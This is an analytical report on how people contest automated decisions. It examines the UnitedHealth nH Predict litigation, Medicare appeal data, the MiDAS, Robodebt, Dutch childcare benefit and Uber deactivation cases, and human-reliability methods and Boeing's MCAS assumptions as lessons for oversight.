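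UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses anyone care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

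The tool could still affect who loses care under this arrangement. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use it to help set the dates for checking whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although it says the coordinators make the final choice. An early estimate could therefore lead to an early check, and a doctor might then end cover that nobody would otherwise have questioned until later. Finding out whether and how often this happens would require naviHealth's records.

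The court has not decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The trial would therefore be about who made the decisions, not whether they were medically right, so even a verdict for the plaintiffs would not establish an error rate.

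The plaintiffs have, however, won access to a good deal of evidence. In an *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce papers from its internal AI review board and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. It may withhold the tool's source code, data and rules.

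Elkins also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. This is suggestive, but UnitedHealth adopted both at once, so the increase cannot be attributed to the tool alone.

The inspector general's figures for naviHealth have the same problem. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities in the review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. But UnitedHealth says that care coordinators have not used nH Predict for these admission requests since May 2023. If so, the 97% reversal rate is evidence about naviHealth's reviewers, not the tool. Lokken's dispute was about the length of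 a stay, which these figures do not cover.

The case is still far from trial. UnitedHealth recently asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, based on the principle that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Elkins allowed the change on 1 September and asked both sides to propose new dates, according to the District Court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but those dates may now be later.

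### What keeps people from contesting a decision

Patients whose insurer refuses to pay at least know about the refusal, but other people may not know that a system was involved. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

Some people know about the decision but cannot see what was wrong with it. Hiring software at iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. A single rejection looks normal to the applicant, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Similarly, the Medicare plaintiffs allege that their policy documents did not mention AI, so a patient could have appealed without thinking to ask about a computer's estimate.

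Someone who suspects an error then has to work out whether to complain to the company, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, since each handles different problems. In 2019, customers alleged that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men with similar finances, and one reported that no appeal had worked. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. An effective complaints process could still have helped by explaining to customers how the bank had set their limits.

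California's draft rules would have required businesses to tell consumers that they could complain to the privacy agency or the attorney general. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists this among the requirements that the agency deleted, including from the section on correcting inaccurate data. Many consumers will not know that they can still complain.

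Evidence is harder to get because the deployer usually holds it. The nH Predict plaintiffs needed lawyers, more than two years and a court order to get many of the documents they wanted. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages, too many for a patient to work through alone.

Waiting for an appeal also puts the person affected at a disadvantage. In 2025, the large Medicare Advantage insurers typically answered a standard request in about a day, and KFF attributes this speed partly to AI and other technology. But when an insurer initially refused care after a hospital stay, the patient waited an average of five to six days longer for it. Many plans charge patients for each extra day in hospital, so going home without the care may be cheaper than waiting for an appeal.

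Fear of retaliation matters most when the relationship continues after the challenge. Patients rarely have to worry that an insurer will punish them for appealing, but an employee who challenges a performance score still has to work for the manager who uses it. The same fear may stop staff from reporting errors in other people's cases. If the allegations about discipline at naviHealth are true, care coordinators who saw patients recovering more slowly than predicted had good reason to keep quiet.

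These obstacles affect some people more than others. Surveys in the EU have found that people who are older, widowed, less educated or living alone are especially reluctant to go to court, however much money they have lost. Many patients who need a nursing facility belong to these groups. A low appeal rate may therefore reflect who was denied care as well as how many denials were correct.

### Does opting out hide faults or expose them?

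Opting out protects the person who does it, but it may also hide the system's faults from the deployer, because the people who opt out are often those who read notices and would complain about a bad decision.

A hypothetical lender's system wrongly rejects 5% of its 10,000 applicants. Five hundred applicants are alert and would contest a wrong rejection 80% of the time, while the other 9,500 would do so 4% of the time. If nobody can opt out, the lender receives 20 justified complaints from the alert group and 19 from everyone else. If all the alert applicants opt out, it receives only the 19. Complaints fall by about half, but the system still wrongly rejects 5% of the people it assesses. The lender loses even more information if people opt out because they have unusual records, since those cases are the most likely to reveal a fault.

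The opposite argument is that opt-outs expose a system's faults by creating a comparison group. If loan officers approve 60% of the people who opted out, while the system approves 45% of the rest, the lender has a reason to investigate, although the people who opted out might simply have better finances.

Comparisons of self-selected groups can mislead, as American health insurance shows. People choose between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage, although they are choosing an insurer rather than opting out of AI. In 2024, traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of the prior authorisation requests it reviewed, about three times the share in Medicare Advantage. But traditional Medicare requires authorisation for only a few services, including some that had been used unnecessarily. It issued about 5 denials per 1,000 people covered, compared with about 124 by Medicare Advantage insurers.

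Randomisation can solve the problem of self-selection. The lender could show a prominent opt-out notice to a random half of its applicants and an ordinary notice to the other half. Suppose 12% of the first group opt out, compared with 2% of the second, and 51% of the first group get a loan, compared with 50% of the second. Because the notices were assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The one-point difference in approvals therefore comes from the extra 10% of applicants who opted out, and having a loan officer decide raised their chance of approval by about ten percentage points.

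A one-point difference could easily be due to chance with 10,000 people in each half but would be unlikely to be with 50,000, so only large deployers could run such a test. The result also wouldn't prove that the system was wrong, because the loan officers might be too generous. The lender would still have to examine individual cases or see who repaid.

Opting out can therefore have both effects, but the loss of complaints is more likely because it happens without anyone doing anything. The comparison is useful only if the deployer records who opted out and studies what happened to them. A deployer that offers an opt-out should at least not treat a fall in complaints as evidence that the system has improved.

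Opt-outs may have another benefit that does not depend on statistics, because they keep some staff in practice at deciding without the system. This kind of practice may have helped Allegheny County's call workers notice faulty scores.

### The case for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have an individual right to challenge significant AI decisions. US proposals at the time focused on checking systems in advance and supervising them as a whole, and Kaminski and Urban want to add a right to contest to these measures. They model it on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away something important. Hearings can make decisions more accurate, because the person affected often knows facts that the decision-maker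 lacks. Holding a hearing also treats that person as someone entitled to respond.

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law specifies the procedure in detail and whether it specifies when the person should win. The GDPR's right to contest, for example, does neither.

US law on credit card bills, another of their examples, is much more specific. If a customer disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must resolve the matter within two billing cycles and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The customer therefore keeps the money while the company investigates, unlike the parents whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended.

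Critics object that a right to contest puts the work on the person who has been harmed, and the Medicare figures support them. People appealed only about one denial in nine, even though they had a right to appeal and a high chance of success. Low appeal rates can also benefit insurers. An insurer that denied too many requests but reversed every denial that was appealed would have a high reversal rate, yet it would avoid paying for most of the care it wrongly refused. In 2024, insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials.

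Another objection is cost, since Medicare Advantage insurers would have to decide nearly nine times as many appeals if everyone appealed. They might respond by automating appeals, which could repeat the original error, or by approving more requests at the start. Approving more requests would be welcome only where people needed the care.

The design of an appeals process may affect how often insurers reverse their denials. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and the marketplaces for individual insurance have no such automatic check. In 2025, the large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review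 makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal, but differences in patients and treatments may also explain some of the gap.

Independent review helps only the people who appeal. A regulator could reach the others by sampling unchallenged denials when the reversal rate is very high. The inspector general recommended that the agency running Medicare address the causes of so many reversals of nursing facility denials. The agency did not say whether it agreed.

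## What happened when systems failed without an effective human check?

Like the Medicare Advantage patients who appealed, Australians who took a Robodebt demand to a tribunal usually won. The government corrected their debts but kept using the same calculation against everyone else. Robodebt is one of four well-documented failures in which an organisation cut people's income because of an automated result. The others are Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Uber's deactivation of drivers. Courts, regulators or official inquiries have examined all four, so it is possible to trace who noticed the errors and how long the repairs took.

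### Michigan: fraud by default

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS used fixed rules, not machine learning. One rule spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in January, lost her job, and claimed benefits in February and March. She would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter, so her truthful report of no earnings in February would look false.

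MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer came within about ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud without requiring staff to review the case. Fraud requires intent to deceive, which MiDAS inferred from silence or from a box the person had ticked. The state demanded the benefit back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), when it allowed claimants to sue agency officials.

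The people accused were the first to notice the errors. Many learned of the accusations only when the state took their tax refunds, after the appeal deadline had passed. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and in August the agency stopped relying on MiDAS alone to determine fraud.

The agency then reviewed its past findings and concluded that roughly 85% of the about 40,000 MiDAS had made alone were wrong. Unlike a reversal rate, this figure includes findings that nobody had appealed. The agency refunded about $21 million. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages for the seizures, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million in compensation.

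### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used a similar shortcut from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. It took people's earnings from tax records, divided them evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had declared while on benefit. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then was out of work and on benefit for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000. This scheme also relied on simple rules, and the Royal Commission that later investigated it called it "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

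Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on the person's actual income in that fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a long extract from the commission's report, states that the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DHS manager had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

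DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted each person, and asked the employer for exact payment details if the mismatch remained. Robodebt dropped these steps and left it to the person to disprove the debt.

Responding to DHS was often very hard. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it sent letters to addresses that were years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual earnings, which were correct, without knowing that the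 system would then average them. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The errors became public soon after September 2016, when DHS expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers and social media carried many reports of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month and identified averaging as a cause.

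DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to fix practical problems but kept averaging, and ministers attacked the critics in the media. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission did not refer her or the DHS manager for prosecution because their key admissions to it could not be used in a criminal court.

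The Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November 2019. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It promised to withdraw all these debts and refund what it had collected. Some people did owe money, though often less than the government had claimed.

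The 2021 judgment also approved a class action settlement of A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. The judge saw little evidence then that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered such evidence, and the claimants reopened the case. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further A$475 million in June. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death connected to Robodebt. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028. Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive a payment.

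### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. For years, it could withdraw the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts.

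Software played a smaller part than it did in Michigan or Australia. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores. They therefore lacked the information to challenge a score. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

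The authority came to suspect many parents without using the model. In 2014 it stopped the benefit of about 300 families because it suspected fraud at their childminding agency. These parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, were among the first to object. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the authority had treated them unfairly and should compensate them, but the first payments came more than two years later, after sustained pressure from journalists and members of parliament.

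The all-or-nothing approach ended in October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, changed its interpretation of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Regulators found no human involvement in Uber's deactivation of driver accounts. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Dutch data protection authority's account of the period between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. If it detected signs of fraud or a rating that was too low, it automatically deactivated the account, and the driver could no longer earn through Uber. The authority found that deactivations were temporary in fraud cases but could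 become permanent for drivers whose ratings stayed low, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The rule that cut off drivers below a set rating was simple. The fraud detection looked for behaviour such as unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The regulators' statements do not make clear whether the fraud detection used machine learning.

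Drivers in France noticed the problem and took it to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. In 2020 the association filed a collective complaint for more than 170 of them with CNIL, the French data protection regulator (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

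The complaint led to three fines. Uber was fined €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. On 21 August 2026, the authority announced the third fine, €824.99 million for the automated deactivations, about four years after the conduct had ended. PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry, calculates that the third fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%. Uber is contesting all three fines.

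Uber disputes much of the regulator's account. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did, though the wording may be the journalist's. The appeal will have to settle which human checks existed at the time and which came later.

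Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total.

The Dutch state keeps the fine, so none of it goes to the drivers. No compensation for them was reported when the authority announced the decision. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped the French drivers obtain their data, said then that it was still preparing a class action.

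### Dates and sums

| Case | Period of the practice | A clear public warning | Practice stopped | Delay after the warning | Money returned or debts cancelled | Further compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 to August 2015 | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months | About $21 million refunded | $20 million, agreed in 2022 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | Press reports and charities' letter, December 2016 | November 2019 | Almost 3 years | A$1.763 billion in debts withdrawn, including A$751 million to refund | A$112 million in 2021; A$475 million in 2026 |
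| Dutch childcare benefits | Until October 2019 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years and 2 months | Included in the compensation scheme | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
| Uber | 2018 to 2022 | Collective complaint, 2020 | 2022 | About 2 years | None reported | None reported; lawsuit in preparation |

The delays would be longer if measured from the earliest warning. About five years before Robodebt ended, government lawyers questioned its use of income averaging. The Dutch parents began objecting in 2014, and claimants in Michigan complained before anyone sued.

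Compensation took years longer than stopping the practices. Michigan agreed to its settlement seven years after it ended automatic fraud findings, and Australia's latest payments are due to begin about seven years after it ended averaging. A person who had to borrow to pay a false debt in 2017 may have repaid that loan long before receiving any compensation for the harm.

The table also shows that a large sum is not necessarily a good remedy. The Uber fine is larger than the new Robodebt settlement, but none of it has gone to drivers. It may still deter other companies if it is upheld on appeal.

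### How much of the harm came from missing oversight?

Michigan came closest to testing whether a conscientious official checking every decision could have prevented the harm without a change in the rules. The agency reviewed about 22,600 fraud findings in which staff had taken some part and concluded that roughly 44% were wrong, compared with 85% of those MiDAS made alone. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the whole difference can't be attributed to their involvement. But an error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of fraud, which suggests that adding a person to this process would not have been enough.

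Robodebt provides stronger evidence. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version in which staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. When the online system failed, DHS brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but averaging continued for more than two years. An official who has to apply an unlawful formula will get the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully they work. In the earlier formula, *h* would be close to zero because of the official's instructions, and a better screen or training about automation bias would hardly change it.

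The older reviews, in which staff asked employers for exact dates, would have caught many of Robodebt's errors. But keeping that level of oversight would have forced the government to choose a far smaller programme. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and at 20,000 files a year DHS staff would have needed about 43 years to review them. Most of the A$1.7 billion the government expected to save from its package of welfare measures depended on removing this human work.

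In the Netherlands, people were involved throughout. Officials reviewed the files the model selected, other officials demanded repayment, and judges upheld the demands. They were applying a harsh interpretation of the law, so the policy was the main cause of the harm. The model's use of nationality was a separate wrong, because it influenced who had to go through this process.

Uber offers the strongest case for blaming missing oversight. Before suspending an account over a suspicious detour, a person could have asked the driver about it and learned that a road was closed. But no published figures show how many deactivations this check would have prevented. If Uber's policy was to remove everyone below a certain rating, a reviewer who only confirmed the rating would have changed nothing. In a 2023 ruling on other Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human review had been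 symbolic in this way.

Reversing the burden of proof did more harm in Michigan and Australia than the lack of a reviewer alone. Any method of finding overpayments will produce some false matches. If the agency must prove each debt, it has to drop a false match when the evidence does not support it. Under Australia's Robodebt, a false match became a debt unless the person disproved it, and the pilots had already suggested that about 60% of people would not make contact. Michigan's MiDAS went further by treating silence as grounds for finding fraud. Dutch parents also had to produce complete records or lose their entire childcare benefit.

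Robodebt did more damage because the government ignored warnings. Most of the reviews took place after the government had good reason to end the scheme. The Royal Commission thinks its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports that DHS carried out 220,439 reviews before then and 928,751 afterwards, so stopping at that point would have avoided about 81% of them. The share of wrong debts that came later may be different, since not every review led to a debt and DHS had changed parts of the process.

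Automation still made a large difference because it applied a bad rule to so many people so quickly. At launch, the online system sent as many letters in a week as staff had previously reviewed files in a year. Staff applying the same formula by hand would have made the same kind of error, but newspapers and tribunals would have had far more time to expose it before it affected hundreds of thousands of people.

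HMRC's Child Benefit exercise also reversed the burden of proof, but HMRC accepted within weeks that something was wrong. Accepting this was probably easier because HMRC did not have to defend a legal position or public promise of savings on the scale of Robodebt's.

### Why winning a case did not stop Robodebt

Throughout the scheme, people in Australia could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review their debts. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The commission found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law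 as Carney had.

In each case it lost, DHS followed the tribunal's order to look for better evidence of that person's income and recalculate the debt. It did not apply the tribunal's reasoning to anyone else, although the law required the government to have due regard to relevant decisions when applying its policy.

DHS could have appealed to the tribunal's second level if it thought Carney's rulings were wrong, but it never did. An appeal would have made the argument public. The tribunal did not publish decisions from its first level, where it heard these cases, so a newspaper or charity could know about one person's victory without knowing there were hundreds like it. The official who ran the department's internal reviews told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*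 (2023).

The 545 decisions amount to about one for every 800 people with a debt based on averaging, so they were mainly useful as evidence about the formula, and DHS ignored that evidence.

A tribunal ruling eventually led the Department of Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice in 2018. The ruling relied on an article Carney had published after leaving the tribunal. In a draft delivered that August, the firm said that the government could not use averaging in this way. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

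Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers told DHS in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS then recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, instead of defending averaging in court. This corrected the applicant's account, but it also helped DHS avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful while it continued to average other people's incomes.

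Advice about the method itself made the difference. DHS had also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. In the second case, *Amato*, the government settled and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. The minister announced the end of averaging shortly before the settlement became final.

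Individual applicants had established that the formula was wrong, but it took a claim on behalf of the whole group to get refunds for everyone. Lawyers filed the class action on the day of the minister's announcement. The government agreed to pay the refunds only after the Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that it was bound to lose the part of the case that sought the money back.

The Dutch authority also did not extend corrections to everyone affected. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of one of the parents from the suspected childminding agency. An internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, then wrote that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the whole group, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The Ombudsman's report that summer also covered only this group, while parents elsewhere were still losing a whole year's benefit under the all-or-nothing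 approach. Their position changed only in 2019, when the Council of State reinterpreted the law for all parents. The same court had upheld the harsh interpretation for years, so earlier appeals had often confirmed the error.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention, so that individual rulings would have more influence. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. Finally, it proposed giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

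Uber's drivers instead complained as a group, through an association acting for more than 170 people. Uber therefore could not have ended the matter by restoring one driver's account, and the regulator examined the system that had deactivated the drivers. Even so, six years passed between the complaint and the fine.

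## How do other regulated technologies find and repair failures?

An airline passenger can decline to fly but cannot opt out of the aircraft's control software, which everyone on board depends on. Patients have more choice because they can refuse a medicine or an implant, but they rarely choose the software that a hospital laboratory uses to identify an infection.

These fields therefore rely mainly on safeguards that protect people who never make a choice or a complaint. Manufacturers study how a product could fail, and regulators check that work before the product goes on sale. After that, pilots, doctors and companies report faults, investigators look for causes, and the manufacturer changes or withdraws the product for everyone. Robodebt lacked this last step. Hundreds of tribunal rulings corrected individual debts but left the formula unchanged. Aviation and medicine have spent decades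 trying to make one failure lead to a fix for everyone, with mixed results.

### Where a person ranks among the safeguards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to control risks in a set order. They must first remove or reduce a risk through safe design. If some risk remains, they must add protective measures, such as alarms, where appropriate. They may rely on warnings and user training only for the risk that is still left.

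A nurse setting a pump that delivers a drug into a vein might type 100 where the prescription says 10. A pump that physically cannot run fast enough to cause an overdose is safe by design. An alarm that stops the pump at an unusual dose is a protective measure, and a label telling nurses to check the decimal point is a warning. The physical limit works even if the nurse is tired or has never used the pump, while the label works only if the nurse reads it, remembers it and acts on it.

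The same categories apply to HMRC's Child Benefit exercise. Adding ferry data to the match improved the design. Automatically checking payroll records before stopping any payment is a protective measure, and reminding staff that airline records can be wrong is a warning. The AI Act's duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias is also close to a warning, so a device engineer would expect little from it unless the developer had already dealt with the risk in other ways.

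### Putting a number on the human check

Engineers in nuclear power use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at a particular task, so that they can include that failure in the same calculation as a broken pump. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its analysts a guide to one such method, SPAR-H. The analysts decide whether the task involves diagnosing a problem, carrying out an action or both, and rate conditions such as available time, stress and training. From these ratings they calculate an error probability, which they raise if an earlier error makes this one more likely.

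The SPAR-H method starts from an error rate of one in 100 for a diagnosis. The analyst multiplies this by ten if the operator has barely enough time and doubles it for high stress, so an operator under both pressures is expected to misjudge one situation in five (0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2). These figures describe control rooms and would not transfer to a recruiter or a benefits official. But the method requires the analyst to record working conditions before relying on a person to catch errors, and a deployer could do the same for its human overseers.

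The last step, the adjustment for earlier errors, matters most when an organisation adds a second checker. Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 1,000 uses, and a checker misses one wrong valve in ten. One wrong valve in 10,000 uses then gets past the checker. A second checker who works independently and also misses one in ten reduces this to one in 100,000. If the second checker just copies the first one's answer, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

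Most real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. In general,

**wrong valves that get past both checkers = fault rate × m × d**

where *m* is the chance that the first checker misses a fault, and *d* is the chance that the second checker misses a fault the first has already missed. THERP, a method from 1983 on which SPAR-H builds, offers five levels of dependence, each with a formula for *d*. The table applies them to the valve.

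| Dependence between the checkers | Formula for *d* | *d* when m = 0.1 | Wrong valves missed per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 22.9% | 23 |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Under SPAR-H, analysts assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless they can give a good reason for less. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) limits this rule to checkers who watch over the operator's shoulder, particularly when the two know and trust each other.

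They also explain why errors carry over from one person or task to the next. If an operator understands the situation but presses the wrong button, a further error is no more likely than usual. If the operator has misunderstood the situation, later actions will probably be wrong too, until new information changes that understanding. A different crew or a long gap does not guarantee an independent assessment, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief.

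Whaley and Kelly describe a real event at a nuclear plant that had shut down. A relief valve opened and stayed open, and about 2,000 gallons of cooling water drained away before operators isolated the leak, which took them up to 17 minutes. Analysts then asked what would have happened if the operators had not believed their instruments. The falling water would eventually have made the pumps draw in vapour and set off alarms, with 70 minutes to add water and save the core. Because the alarms would have forced the operators to reconsider, the analysts treated this second chance to respond as independent of the first.

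On this account, a second check is valuable when it brings new evidence. A second recruiter who sees the same score of 48 out of 100 will probably agree with the first, while one who opens the CV may notice the missing ten years. The AI Act requires two people to verify a face match separately, but two officers who compare the same blurred photograph can easily make the same mistake. Under Robodebt, officials' checks were almost entirely dependent on each other, because every official had to apply the same averaging formula.

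### What Boeing assumed its pilots would do

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of either one alone. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

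The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this risk. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determined how rare the failure had to be. US guidance allowed a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion.

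Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would readily recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the control column. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve that force, without needing exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

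Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. In a real sensor failure, the crew would also get false speed and altitude warnings, and a device called a "stick shaker" would rattle the control column to warn of a stall. The simulator tests left out these warnings, so they measured only how pilots respond to a single, clear problem.

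The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, examined the FAA's rules of thumb for pilot reaction times, which assumed that someone flying manually would notice a fault within about one second and respond within three. In a passage quoted in AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel wrote that accidents showed pilots can take significantly longer. Boeing had some evidence of this from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

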